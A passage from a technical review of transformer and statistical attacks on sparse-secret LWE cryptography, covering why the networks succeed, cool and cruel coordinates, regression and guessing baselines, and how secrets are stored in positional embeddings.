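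The shuffle is also better evidence than the 210 experiments, which compare different secrets, because it keeps the secret and the original samples the same and the outcome changes with the share.

### A formula for the highest weight

The threshold leads to a simple scaling law. About 68% of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its mean. So if a·s roughly follows a bell curve, a share of 67% means that its standard deviation is about q/2. A sum of h independent entries, each with standard deviation σₐ, has a standard deviation of √h·σₐ. Recovery therefore requires

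√h·σₐ ≤ q/2.

Uniform entries have σₐ = q/√12, which gives h ≤ 3. If reduction multiplies the standard deviation by a factor α, the limit becomes

h ≤ 3/α².

Halving the entries should therefore quadruple the recoverable weight. Changing a coordinate of the secret from 1 to -1 doesn't affect the standard deviation, so ternary secrets should be about as hard to recover as binary ones. VERDE found roughly this.

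The limit of 3 matches the highest weight that SALSA recovered in most dimensions. It isn't strict, because SALSA also recovered secrets of weight 4 at n = 30 and n = 50, where only 60% of samples avoid wrapping.

SALSA also provides a test without lattice reduction. To restrict the range of the entries of a, Wenger and colleagues drew them from 0 up to a fraction of q. With n = 50, this raised the highest recovered weight from 4 to 15. Here α is simply that fraction:

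| Largest entry | Predicted weight | Highest weight recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60q | 8 | 8 |
| 0.55q | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50q | 12 | 10 |
| 0.45q | 15 | 12 |
| 0.40q | 19 | 15 (highest tested) |
| 0.35q | 24 | 13 |

SALSA's results are close to the prediction in the first two rows but fall short of it in most of the others, although Li and colleagues call the match close. Chance also affects which secrets SALSA recovers. With entries up to 0.55q, it recovered a secret of weight 10 but not one of weight 9.

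These experiments also show that the NoMod share, taken literally, is not quite the right quantity for predicting recovery. Entries between 0 and 0.4q average 0.2q, so fifteen of them add up to 3q on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45q. Almost every sample wraps, so the share is practically zero, yet SALSA recovered the secret. It helps that about 74% of the samples wrap exactly three times, because a network could get those right by adding the correct entries and always subtracting 3q. The scaling law allows for this because it depends only on the spread of the sums, not their centre.

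### Why VERDE did better than predicted

On reduced data, the law underestimates what the networks can do:

| n | Bits in q | Reduction factor | Predicted weight | Highest binary weight recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 0.77 | 5 | 6 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.63 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | 20 | 0.43 | 16 | 33 |
| 512 | 41 | 0.519 | 11 | 20 |
| 512 | 41 | 0.423 | 17 | 40 |
| 512 | 41 | 0.323 | 29 | 63 |

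In dimension 512, the predictions run from 11 to 29 and the results from 20 to 63, about twice as high. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to uneven reduction, which makes some secrets easier to recover than others of the same weight. The law describes a typical secret, but the table lists the best result from several.

Data from FRESCA support this explanation. The paper lists the NoMod shares of ten secrets of weight 63 on VERDE's data. With a reduction factor of 0.323, the bell curve predicts a share of 50%. The actual shares ranged from 43% to 63% and averaged 53%, so the prediction is about right for the average secret. The angular model recovered only the two secrets with the highest shares, 60% and 63%.

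Two other results fit less well. The derivation ignores the error. Leaving it out is harmless for SALSA's samples but not for reduced samples, whose errors are 70% to 90% as large as a random number modulo q. Including an error of relative size r changes the limit to (3 - r²)/α², which lowers the predictions by 16% to 27% and widens the gap.

The law is even less accurate for Gaussian secrets. A coordinate of 3 contributes as much to the variance as nine coordinates of 1, so with VERDE's best reduction the law predicts success only up to about three nonzero coordinates. VERDE found the positions of up to 16. This counts against the law even though positions are easier to find than values, because the law was meant to describe when the network learns anything at all.

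### An attack that only adds

If the networks succeed mainly by adding, a method that can only add should do about as well. Bassotto and colleagues built such a method for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in October 2025. Their attack, also called NoMod, replaces the transformer with a linear model and treats wrapped samples as outliers.

The method first turns the structured problem into plain LWE. Multiplying by a fixed polynomial is the same as multiplying by a matrix, so a Module-LWE secret of k polynomials with n coefficients each becomes an ordinary secret with nk coordinates. The lattice reduction starts with four rounds of flatter, followed by BKZ with a block size of 20. When four rounds make no progress, the block size increases by 10, up to a maximum of 40.

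The attacker then ranks the reduced samples by how likely they are to have wrapped. From the entries of a and the distribution of the secret, one can estimate the standard deviation σ that b would have without the modulus. The expected share of unwrapped samples is

erf(q / (2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function of statistics. For σ = q/2 this gives 68%, which is VERDE's threshold again. Bassotto and colleagues trained on 75% of their samples, and for some sparse secrets 10% was enough.

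The last step is the regression. With least squares, a few wrapped samples can dominate the fit, because their residuals r = b - a·s are so large. Bassotto and colleagues used Tukey's biweight loss, which stops growing beyond a cut-off c:

loss = (c²/6)·(1 - (1 - (r/c)²)³) if |r| ≤ c, and c²/6 otherwise.

In the example, the true secret leaves residuals of 18 for the wrapped sample and -1 for the other. Least squares assigns them penalties of 324 and 1. With c = 4, the biweight penalties are 2.67 and 0.47. Any residual larger than 4 in magnitude gets the same penalty of 2.67, so the wrapped sample no longer pulls the fit towards itself. The fitted coefficients are estimates of the secret, so no separate readout is necessary. The attacker rescales them, rounds them to allowed values and checks the guess on the original samples.

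Bassotto and colleagues also tried to undo the wrapping by choosing the most likely value among b, b + q, b - q and so on. This helped with binary secrets but not with ternary ones. For a binary secret, the expected sum is h/n times the total of the entries of a, which gives some indication of the right value. For a ternary secret with random signs, the expected sum is always zero, so the most likely value is always b itself. The guess can fail even with a binary secret. The wrapped sample in the example has an expected sum of -2.5, which is closer to b = 5 than to the correct -12.

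In SALSA's settings, the regression recovered a secret with 25 ones at n = 50 in 42 seconds, while SALSA needed 50 hours for a secret with four. That comparison says little about transformers, because SALSA trained on unreduced samples. VERDE is a fairer opponent:

| n | Bits in q | VERDE: factor | VERDE: binary / ternary | Regression: factor | Regression: binary / ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
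| 256 | 12 | 0.77 | 8 / 9 | 0.72 | 7 / 7 |
| 256 | 20 | 0.43 | 33 / 24 | 0.36 | 31 / 29 |
| 350 | 21 | 0.61 | 12 / 13 | 0.56 | 12 / 11 |
| 350 | 27 | 0.38 | 36 / 36 | 0.38 | 28 / 25 |

VERDE's 8 in the first row is based on one success in a hundred attempts at that weight. The linear model comes close to the transformer in the first three rows, but it used better-reduced data each time. In the last row, where the reduction factors are equal, the transformer recovered clearly denser secrets. It also had about seven times as many samples, so the difference may not come from the model.

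With Kyber's modulus of 3,329, the regression recovered a Ring-LWE secret with 77 nonzero coordinates at n = 120 in seven hours. At n = 256, the most nonzero coordinates it recovered in a secret was 6. It also reached 6 for a Module-LWE secret of two polynomials with 256 coefficients each, where FRESCA's transformer reached 9 with far more computation.

The regression cannot compute a remainder, so its success shows that a shortcut is enough to recover many of the secrets that transformers recover. This result doesn't establish whether the transformers use that shortcut.

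### The threshold moves

Better encodings and more training both lower the 67% limit, which makes it harder to interpret. Among secrets with weights from 59 to 63 in dimension 512, the angular model recovered all eight for which at least 58% of samples didn't wrap, two of the four at 56%, and none below that. In dimension 1,024, it recovered a secret of weight 11 at 61% but failed on two others at 62%.

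Training on more data and repeating samples improves recovery further. Alfarano and colleagues trained on unreduced samples with n = 64 and a 20-bit modulus. For these samples, the share that doesn't wrap around the modulus depends only on the secret's weight. It is 67% for weight 3, 60% for weight 4, 55% for weight 5 and 51% for weight 6.

For secrets of weight 3, the models always succeeded with one million samples, each used once. At weight 4, with errors included, they succeeded with four million samples used four times each. Weight 5 required either 20 million samples used 20 times each or 50 million used 10 times each, and weight 6 required 50 million used 20 times each. The experiments tried three secrets per weight and counted recovering one of them as a success.

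So a network can recover a secret even when almost half of its training samples wrap. The share of samples that don't wrap seems to determine how much training is needed, and the 67% threshold was the limit for VERDE's training. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) expresses the same limit in terms of the secret, which can have at most three ones in the coordinates that lattice reduction leaves large.

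### What the threshold says about the network

Stevens and colleagues conclude from the NoMod results that the models are not yet learning modular arithmetic. They think the attack works when a high share of samples never wrap around the modulus because the problem is then close enough to linear regression. In *Machine learning for modular multiplication*, Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024) also say VERDE's finding casts doubt on whether SALSA's models had learned modular operations.

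The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the threshold. The threshold shows which training sets a network can learn from, and a network learning the modular algorithm might need the same ones. Suppose a·s follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and represent b as a point on a circle. The correlation between a single coordinate of a and that point then contains the factor

e^(-2π²σ²/q²).

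This factor is 0.29 for σ = q/4, 0.007 for σ = q/2 and 0.0008 for σ = 0.6q. Even a network that eventually adds angles must learn which coordinates matter, and this correlation is the easiest signal to start from. The signal almost vanishes near the point where VERDE's networks begin to fail, so both hypotheses predict a threshold and that more data will lower it.

Least squares recovers none of the secret when the entries are uniform, and only about 1.4% of each true coefficient when they follow a bell curve with σ = q/2. If the networks are using a linear rule, they must be fitting it in a way that discounts the wrapped samples, as the biweight loss does. Cross-entropy, the loss in VERDE's main model, allows this because it penalises a distant wrong answer no more than a near one. A network can put most of its probability near the ordinary sum and spread the rest thinly over the other values.

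### Separating an adder from a modular algorithm

The most direct test is to measure accuracy separately for wrapped and unwrapped samples. Researchers know the secret, so they can sort the test set this way and compare each prediction with the exact value of a·s mod q instead of b, which can contain large errors. Only a network that adds without reducing modulo q should do much worse on the wrapped samples.

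A second test keeps the remainder fixed and changes the ordinary sum. In the example, entries of 2 and 2 in the two relevant positions add to 4, and entries of -5 and -8 add to -13, which is also 4 modulo 17. A model that uses the modular algorithm gives the same answer for both, while a model that only adds gives different answers. The test vectors should resemble the training data, since otherwise a wrong answer might only mean that the input was unfamiliar.

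Researchers could also remove all the unwrapped samples from the training set. The modular rule would still fit every remaining sample, but plain addition would fit none, so a network that still recovered the secret could not be relying on plain addition. It might instead have learned to subtract q once from every sum, so the remaining samples should include several different numbers of wrap-arounds.

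Lauter and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring perfect accuracy on unseen inputs. They trained transformers to multiply by a secret number modulo a prime, and the models met this standard only for small primes and small secrets, where they could memorise the answers.

They also tried circular regression, which builds in the modulus by treating b as an angle. It adjusts a guess for s to minimise the negative sum of cos(2π(b - a·s)/q). This loss has a deep, narrow valley at the right answer and is nearly flat elsewhere, so gradients are of little help in finding it. For a prime modulus of 115,301, the method found 12 of 20 secrets in between 10,575 and 115,134 steps, whereas trying every possible value would take at most 115,301.

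SALSA and its successors stop training once they recover the secret, which happens before the network is accurate, so they cannot be judged by that standard at that point. A fair test would have to continue training after the secret is known and check whether accuracy on the wrapped samples catches up.

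## Coordinates that lattice reduction leaves large

Two secrets of the same weight can cause very different numbers of wrap-arounds, because lattice reduction shrinks some coordinates of *a* far more than others. In *The Cool and the Cruel*, Nolte, Malhou and colleagues (2024) measured the standard deviation of each coordinate across many reduced samples. They found that the first coordinates stay almost uniform and the rest are much smaller, with a sharp step between the two groups. They call a coordinate cruel if its standard deviation is above half that of a uniform number, and cool if it is below.

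| n | Bits in q | Reduction factor | Cruel coordinates | Spread of cool coordinates (uniform = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 0.769 | 143 | 0.27 |
| 512 | 28 | 0.677 | 228 | 0.15 |
| 512 | 41 | 0.413 | 75 | 0.17 |
| 768 | 35 | 0.710 | 373 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 0.704 | 495 | 0.14 |

Nearly all the variance that remains after reduction is in the cruel coordinates, so their number is roughly n times the square of the reduction factor. For n = 512 and a 41-bit modulus, this formula gives 87, while the actual count was 75. Here, one cruel coordinate adds as much variance to a·s as about 35 cool ones. How often the sum wraps therefore depends heavily on the secret's cruel bits, meaning its nonzero entries at cruel coordinates, and much less on its cool bits.

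*Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2026) explains where the step comes from. The starting lattice contains n vectors that have q in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere. BKZ leaves some of these vectors unchanged and shortens the others only in the remaining coordinates. In the coordinates where the unchanged vectors have q, the other vectors' entries end up close to uniform between -q/2 and q/2. Cryptographers already knew this pattern as the Z-shape, although Nolte and colleagues had described their step as distinct from it. Larger BKZ blocks leave fewer cruel coordinates.

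### Guessing the cruel bits

Nolte and colleagues used the step to build an attack without a neural network. The attack guesses the cruel part of the secret, sets the cool part to zero, and computes the residuals b - a·s′ modulo q on reduced samples. If the guess is right, only the cool entries and the error remain, so the residuals cluster around zero. If even one cruel bit is wrong, a uniform entry also remains, and the residuals look almost uniform.

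Suppose q = 17, the secret is (1, 0, 1, 0), and only the first coordinate is cruel. Three reduced samples might be (7, 1, -2, 0) with b = 6, (-8, 2, 1, -1) with b = -8, and (-2, 0, 2, 1) with b = 0. Guessing 1 for the cruel bit leaves residuals of -1, 0 and 2. Guessing 0 leaves 6, -8 and 0. The residuals are smaller overall for 1, so the attacker can tell it is the better guess without knowing the other three bits.

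The attack tries guesses in order of increasing weight and keeps those whose residuals have the lowest variance. For each of these, it sets the cool bits to 1 one at a time, keeping a change only if it lowers the variance. Finally, it checks the complete secret on the original samples. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* found that this bit-by-bit step failed for secrets with a wider range of values, and replaced it with linear regression. Once the cruel part is known and subtracted, most of the remaining sums don't wrap around the modulus, so least squares can estimate all the cool bits at once.

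The running time depends mostly on the number of cruel bits. For secrets of weight 12 with n = 256 and a 12-bit modulus, the search took 28 seconds on one graphics processor with four cruel bits, up to four minutes with five, and a little over an hour with six. About 45% of secrets of that weight have six or fewer cruel bits. With n = 512 and a 41-bit modulus, the search recovered secrets of weight 60 with seven cruel bits in about six minutes. These times don't include lattice reduction.

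Karenin and colleagues showed that, apart from minor details, the attack is a dual attack that Martin Albrecht had already published in 2017. Dual attacks use short vectors, like the rows that lattice reduction produces here, to test whether a guess at part of the secret leaves a vector close to a lattice point.

### The same data with and without a network

*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* compared this attack with a transformer on the same secrets, using data reduced in the same way. It tested Module-LWE with two or three polynomials of 256 coefficients, and Ring-LWE with n = 1,024. In both settings, an attacker can rotate the polynomials to move the cruel region to a sparser part of the secret without reducing the lattice again. Both attacks tried every rotation, which for the transformer meant training 256 or 1,024 networks per secret.

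| Coordinates | Bits in q | Cruel coordinates | Highest weight, transformer | Highest weight, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 12 | 388 | 9 | 11 |
| 512 | 28 | 228 | 18 | 25 |
| 768 | 35 | 381 | 16 | 19 |
| 1,024 | 26 | 750 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 29 | 715 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 495 | 17 | 20 |

Guessing recovered denser secrets than the transformer in every setting, and it was more reliable at weights both attacks could handle. In the first setting, it recovered all ten secrets of weight 7, while the transformer recovered one. It also needed about a twentieth of the lattice reduction, because it used 100,000 reduced samples and the transformer used two million.

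The transformer trains on the same short vectors, and Karenin and colleagues conclude that the trained model appears to work as a dual distinguisher too. However, it could find the cruel bits without trying every combination. With 143 cruel coordinates, going from five cruel bits to six multiplies the number of combinations by 23. A network that ranks the coordinates one at a time might avoid this growth, but only if it can learn from secrets with many cruel bits.

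### The three-bit limit

In the benchmark, the transformers recovered only secrets with at most three cruel bits, whatever the secret's distribution. In 2025, Saxena and colleagues still chose secrets with only three or four cruel bits when they checked their TAPAS datasets with both attacks.

Cool bits are easier for a network because their entries are small. Adding a few of them rarely pushes the sum past q/2, so a network can add them as ordinary numbers, or ignore them and treat their contribution as extra error. Cruel entries are nearly uniform, like the entries of unreduced samples. If a secret has four cruel bits, any three of the corresponding entries can't be used to predict b without the fourth, so the network has to find all four and combine them modulo q.

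*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* attributes the limit to wrap-around. But going from three uniform entries to four only lowers the share of unwrapped sums from 67% to 60%, and about half a percent of the sums then need two corrections. Such a gradual change doesn't explain why the limit is exactly three.

The number of combinations rises more steeply. With 34 cruel coordinates, there are 5,984 ways to place three ones and 46,376 ways to place four. With 228, there are 1.9 million and 110 million. By the argument about gradients and parity, each additional cruel bit greatly weakens the signal that training can use to find the right set. A network learning to add and one learning the modular algorithm would both face this difficulty, and more training could help either.

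### More samples, used more than once

In April 2026, Alfarano and colleagues showed that the limit came largely from the amount of training. They trained four-layer encoder-only models with an angular embedding on up to two billion examples each, which took about five days on one graphics processor. They also added a learned embedding that marks each coordinate as cruel or cool. This embedding raised the number of secrets recovered from two to five in a test on five secrets with four cruel bits, using 400 million samples twice each.

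The idea of repeating samples came from earlier work on arithmetic, in which transformers learned multiplication modulo 67 from a small set of repeated examples but usually not from a large set of examples used once. Saxena and colleagues had found a smaller effect when adding 128 numbers modulo 257. Training on 100 million examples, counting repeats, gave an accuracy of 91.5% when each example appeared once, 96.1% when each appeared ten times, and 86.1% when each appeared a thousand times.

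Alfarano and colleagues tested four LWE secrets, each with four cruel bits, at n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus. They trained 16 networks on each secret, and the table shows how many of the four secrets they recovered.

| Different samples | Used once | Twice | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | not run |
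| 400 million | 3 | 4 | 4 | not run | not run |

Repeating samples helps when the number of different samples is fixed. For the same total amount of training, however, new samples worked better in these experiments. Models trained on 400 million samples used once recovered three secrets, while those trained on 200 million used twice recovered one. With five cruel bits, the models never recovered more than one secret of four.

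Four cruel bits were recoverable from less data at n = 512 with a 28-bit modulus, even though that setting has over 220 cruel coordinates instead of 34. Twenty million samples, each used ten times, were enough to recover one secret. Alfarano and colleagues attribute this to the cool bits. In the setting with 34 cruel coordinates, a typical secret with four cruel bits has a weight of about 30, and its 26 cool bits together contribute a spread of about 0.34q. In the setting with over 220, the weight is about 9, and the five cool bits contribute 0.12q. The reduced error is also larger in the setting with 34. Better reduction therefore leaves fewer cruel coordinates, but it makes denser secrets recoverable, and their cool bits add more noise.

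Lattice reduction produced all 400 million samples for the 20-bit modulus, but only 4 to 60 million for the other three settings. To test larger training sets in those three, Alfarano and colleagues generated 400 million synthetic vectors per setting. They drew the cruel entries uniformly and the cool entries from a bell curve. The synthetic vectors worked about as well as real reduced samples.

### A power law for the number of guesses

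The power law that Alfarano and colleagues fitted for one secret of weight 70, at n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus, predicts A, the number of guesses from the distinguisher's ranking that it takes to find the right cruel bits:

ln A = C - α·ln D,

where D is the total number of training examples, counting repeats. They fitted C and α separately for each number of repeats. The last column applies their fits to 400 million examples in total.

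| Uses of each sample | C | α | Different samples, if D = 400 million | Estimated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 0.70 | 400 million | 460,000 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 1.31 | 200 million | 16,000 |
| 5 | 38.1 | 1.45 | 80 million | 12,000 |
| 15 | 42.8 | 1.58 | 27 million | 100,000 |
| 50 | 51.3 | 1.95 | 8 million | 320,000 |

The slope α measures how quickly the number of guesses falls with more training. Doubling D cuts the number of guesses by 38% if samples appear once, by 60% if they appear twice, and by 74% if they appear 50 times. But heavy repetition requires more guesses at first, so using each sample two to five times works best at this amount of training.

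With one million samples used once, the fit gives about 30 million guesses, which is no better than trying every combination of up to eight cruel bits in 34 positions. The later drops in this count therefore show that the network learns which coordinates matter. The exact slopes are less certain, because each point is the best of eight networks and all the points come from a single secret. The advantage of using samples twice is also much larger here than in the counts for four cruel bits, where it disappeared at equal amounts of training.

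### Finding the cool bits one at a time

Each guess for the cruel bits still requires recovering the cool bits, which linear regression does poorly when there are many. With n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus, 52 cool bits produce a sum with a standard deviation of about 0.48q, so nearly a third of the sums wrap even when the cruel part is known. Least squares does not account for the wrapping and underestimates the coefficients for bits equal to 1. It also estimates correlations between coordinates that are uncorrelated, which adds noise to every coefficient.

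Alfarano and colleagues replaced it with stepwise regression. After fitting all the cool coordinates, they assume that the secret bit with the smallest coefficient is zero, remove its coordinate and fit again. They stop when the number of remaining coordinates equals the number of ones they expect. Because most bits of a sparse secret are zero, the early decisions are fairly safe.

Towards the end, most of the remaining bits are ones, and it becomes easier to look for those. If y is the remaining cool sum, subtracting it from the sum of all the remaining entries gives

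(a₁ + … + aₘ) - y = a·(1 - s) minus the error,

again modulo q. This is the same regression problem with zeros and ones exchanged, so the smallest coefficient now marks a one. The attacker records it, subtracts that entry from y, and returns to the original problem when zeros are at least as common. Alfarano and colleagues call this dual stepwise regression.

They compared the methods on 20 secrets per weight, with the cruel bits given and 20 million samples:

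| Cool bits | Total weight | Linear | Stepwise | Dual stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 30 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 38 | 44 | 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 45 | 52 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 52 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

With n = 512 and a 41-bit modulus, the cool coordinates are smaller and the difference narrows. At weight 88, using four million samples, linear regression recovered 12 of 20 secrets and dual stepwise regression recovered all 20.

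This step runs outside the network, so part of the attack's progress on dense secrets comes from better statistics. The new network only has to rank the cruel coordinates, whereas VERDE's network had to reveal every nonzero coordinate.

### The highest weights

The table gives the highest weights that Alfarano and colleagues report for each method:

| n | Bits in q | Cruel bits in the new binary record | Binary: new | Binary: earlier transformers | Binary: guessing | Ternary: new | Ternary: earlier transformers |
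|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 256 | 20 | 8 | 70 | 33 | not run | 55 | 24 |
| 512 | 28 | 5 | 12 | not run | 12 | 10 | not run |
| 512 | 41 | 7 | 75 | 63 | 60 | 75 | 66 |

For the last row, FRESCA's angular model had already reached a binary weight of 66. Each new record is the best result from 80 networks.

The highest weight an attack recovers can be misleading, because a dense secret is easy if few of its ones fall on cruel coordinates. Alfarano and colleagues therefore also estimate the share of all secrets their attack would recover. At n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus, they estimate 98% of secrets with weight 33 and 38% with weight 70, compared with 33% and 0% for VERDE. The 98% and 38% are the shares of secrets with at most eight ones on cruel coordinates, and the 33% is the share with at most three. The estimates therefore count every secret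 within the limit as recoverable, which is optimistic given how few secrets with five ones on cruel coordinates were recovered in the repetition tests.

The column for guessing understates that method because Nolte and colleagues chose weights that took little computing to recover, so their results are not its limits. For a secret of weight 14 in dimension 256, someone guessing only the cruel part has 464 million ways to place five ones in 143 positions. Nolte and colleagues had already searched that space in minutes for secrets of weight 12. Alfarano and colleagues give a figure of 10²² brute-force attempts for the weight-14 case, which counts every possible secret.

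The comparison at n = 512 and a 41-bit modulus also uses different data, with 75 cruel coordinates in the older data and 46 in the newer. Finding seven cruel bits takes up to 2.2 billion guesses with the older data and 64 million with the newer. Guessing would therefore probably recover the new record secret quickly too, even with the larger errors in the newer data.

At n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus, there are only 25 million combinations of up to eight cruel bits, but 62 cool bits and a large error make right and wrong guesses very hard to tell apart. If the sums follow a bell curve, the variance test would need tens of millions of samples per guess. The dataset has 400 million, so the test may be feasible, but nobody has reported trying it. The transformer therefore has not been shown to beat guessing when both methods are seriously tried on the same data.

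### Recovery when most samples wrap

The new results matter for understanding what the network learns, even if guessing takes less computation. Alfarano and colleagues did not report how many of their training samples avoided wrapping, but the measured spreads allow an estimate. If we ignore the error and assume a bell curve, about 39% of the sums avoid wrapping for a secret of weight 70 with eight cruel bits. Another 48% wrap once, and 12% wrap more often. VERDE's networks failed when fewer than about 67% of samples avoided wrapping. A network that only added would have to learn a rule that is wrong for three samples in five, so wrap-free samples alone are a poor explanation for Alfarano and colleagues' success.

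The readout makes so many guesses that it could succeed by chance. It makes 15,000 guesses roughly every 2.5 million examples, so a network trained on two billion examples makes up to 12 million, and the eight cruel bits have only 18 million possible placements. If the guesses differed from one readout to the next, even a random ranking would probably succeed in at least one of 80 runs. Alfarano and colleagues report no control that uses a random ranking.

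This problem affects the settings with small moduli less. At n = 256 and a 12-bit modulus, training on four million samples, each used 15 times, recovered a secret of weight 14 with five cruel bits. All the guesses from 80 such networks would cover only about 6% of the possibilities. At n = 512 and a 28-bit modulus, with 20 million samples used 15 times each, the figure is about 3%. These networks almost certainly learned something about the cruel bits, but the estimated share of wrap-free samples for the weight-14 secret is about 53%, a smaller departure from the old threshold.

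Cool bits and enlarged errors do not affect the experiments on unreduced data in dimension 64, where the networks recovered secrets of weight 6. At that weight, 51% of samples do not wrap. This result and the falling number of guesses in the power law are good evidence that networks can extract the secret from data on which plain addition fails about half the time or more.

It is weaker evidence for a complete modular algorithm. A network that corrects for one wrap-around in either direction would handle 88% of the samples even for the secret with eight cruel bits, and the readout needs only a ranking that is better than chance. Alfarano and colleagues did not measure accuracy separately on wrapped and unwrapped samples, or train with the unwrapped ones removed. Both tests would be easy with the synthetic data, because researchers who generate the samples know the exact sum behind every b.

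## Where the secret is stored in encoder-only models

The networks trained by Alfarano and colleagues can recover a secret from data in which most sums wrap around the modulus, so some of their weights must encode which coordinates matter. Since encoder-only models have no cross-attention to inspect, researchers have to look for this information elsewhere in the network.

Saxena and Lauter were the first to analyze, layer by layer, encoder-only transformers trained on LWE samples with sparse binary secrets. They used linear probes, causal interventions and dimensionality reduction, which identifies the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. They found that the secret is implicitly present in the positional embedding, the table of learned vectors that mark each coordinate's position in the input. The models almost never predicted b exactly, and Saxena and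 Lauter describe them as recovering the secret by "bypassing the standard predictive pathways".

The location is roughly what the architecture would lead one to expect. The claim about bypassing prediction is harder to establish.

### The only weights tied to a coordinate

In an encoder-only model with an angular embedding, the vector that enters the first layer at position i is

E·(cos(2πaᵢ/q), sin(2πaᵢ/q)) + pᵢ.

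E is a learned matrix that all positions share, and pᵢ is row i of the positional table. Alfarano and colleagues also add one of two other vectors, depending on whether the coordinate is cruel or cool. Every later step treats all positions alike, so only the positional table has weights specific to one coordinate. In the standard model that Stevens and colleagues used at n = 512, this table has 512 rows of 512 numbers, or 1.8% of the model's 14.6 million parameters.

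If two rows of the table were identical, swapping the corresponding entries of a could never change the prediction. Take q = 17, s = (1, 0, 1, 0) and a = (12, 5, 9, 3), where the entries of a at the positions where s is 1 add up to 21. Swapping the 12 and the 5 changes the total to 14, so a network that gets both cases right needs different rows for positions 1 and 2. Swapping the 12 and the 9, or the 5 and the 3, leaves the total at 21, so positions 1 and 3 could share a row, and so could positions 2 and 4.

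For any secret, positions with equal secret values can share a row, so a position needs to encode only its secret value. Two different vectors would be enough for a binary secret and three for a ternary one, however large n is.

This is an inference from the form of the sum. It describes the simplest table that would work, which training may not produce. A trained row can also contain remnants of its random starting values, or information about how large the entries at that position usually are. The size information is useless to a network that computes a·s exactly but may help one that is still learning. This would explain why Alfarano and colleagues' models recovered more secrets when a separate embedding marked the cruel coordinates.

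This inference may also explain why pre-training had mixed results. Stevens and colleagues pre-trained one network on 150 secrets, with a token indicating which secret applied. A typical coordinate was nonzero in about 11 of the 150, and two positions were interchangeable only if their values matched in every secret. The table therefore had to identify almost every position individually, and the information about each secret had to come from its token. For a new secret, the network started with a random token and a table organised around the old secrets, which could make a dense new secret harder to learn than it would be from scratch.

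### Labels and the weights that read them

The table has to distinguish positions, but training doesn't necessarily store the secret in it. The table starts out random, so each position already has its own label, and the later weights could learn which labels matter. For example, the attention score for position i includes a term that depends on pᵢ but not on aᵢ. Training could leave the table unchanged and adjust the attention matrices until this term is large where the secret is 1 and small where it is 0. The secret would then be stored in the table and the matrices together, and couldn't be read from either alone.

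Training probably changes both, and how much the table changes depends on its starting values. Stevens and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 and batches of 256 samples. Their standard model processed 700 samples per second and took 26 hours on average to recover a secret, or about 258,000 training steps. If they used the Adam optimiser, as Alfarano and colleagues did, each step moved a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so no weight could move much more than 0.26 in total. That is enough to overwrite a table whose entries start at around 0.04, a common choice at this width, but not one whose entries start at around 1.

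*Learning interpretable positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* reports a strong effect of this kind in other tasks. In a task of predicting masked brain activity, tables that started with small values came to reflect known networks of brain regions, while those that started with large values did not.

Restoring the original random table in a trained LWE network would show where the secret is stored. If the predictions no longer depend on the right coordinates, training stored the secret in the table. If they still do, the later weights learned to use the original labels. Swapping two rows of the table would be less informative, because in this architecture it has exactly the same effect on the prediction as swapping two entries of a, so it can't show which weights hold the secret.

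A different intervention would test whether positions encode anything besides their secret values. It replaces each row with the average of all rows in the same region (cruel or cool) that have the same secret value (one or zero). If the predictions barely change, the network was not using any other differences between rows.

At the opposite extreme, some tasks can be learned by training only the embeddings. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained transformers this way, leaving the layers between the embeddings random. The networks could still perform algorithmic tasks, and the paper describes their solutions as algorithmic computation in low-dimensional subspaces. Running the same experiment on LWE samples would show whether random layers can use a secret stored entirely in the embeddings.

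### When a probe succeeds too easily

Fitting a linear probe to the positional table means finding a vector w and a threshold such that w·pᵢ is above the threshold when the secret has a 1 at position i and below it otherwise. If the table has at least as many dimensions as positions, a suitable w almost always exists, even before training, so finding one is not strong evidence that the table contains the secret.

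If the table is a matrix P with n rows, a linear probe w reads out the secret s when Pw = s. This equation has a solution for every s, including false secrets, if the rows are linearly independent. Random rows are almost certain to be independent when there are no more of them than dimensions. For example, with four positions, the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and the true secret (1, 0, 1, 0), the probe w = (1, 0, 1, 0) reads out the true secret perfectly, but w = (0, 1, 1, 0) reads out a false one just as well.

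Many of the LWE models have position-embedding tables with at least as many dimensions as positions. Stevens and colleagues used 512 dimensions for 512 positions, and Alfarano and colleagues used 256 or 512 dimensions for 256 positions. A probe fitted to all the positions in these tables would succeed whatever the network had learned.

A linear probe can separate even random rows when there are fewer dimensions than positions. Alfarano and colleagues used 256 dimensions for 512 positions and a 41-bit modulus. At that ratio, a probe could separate random rows about half the time if the labels were split evenly between zeros and ones. Sparse labels are easier to separate. With 75 ones among 512 positions, separation usually remains possible until there are about three times as many positions as dimensions.

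The remedy is to fit the probe on some positions and test it on others. An untrained table contains no information about the secret, so a probe fitted to it can't do better than chance on held-out positions. However, with 30 ones among 256 positions, a probe that always predicts 0 is right 88% of the time, and a held-out fifth of the positions contains only about six ones. A better test measures how reliably the probe ranks ones above zeros, and averages the result over many splits and several secrets.

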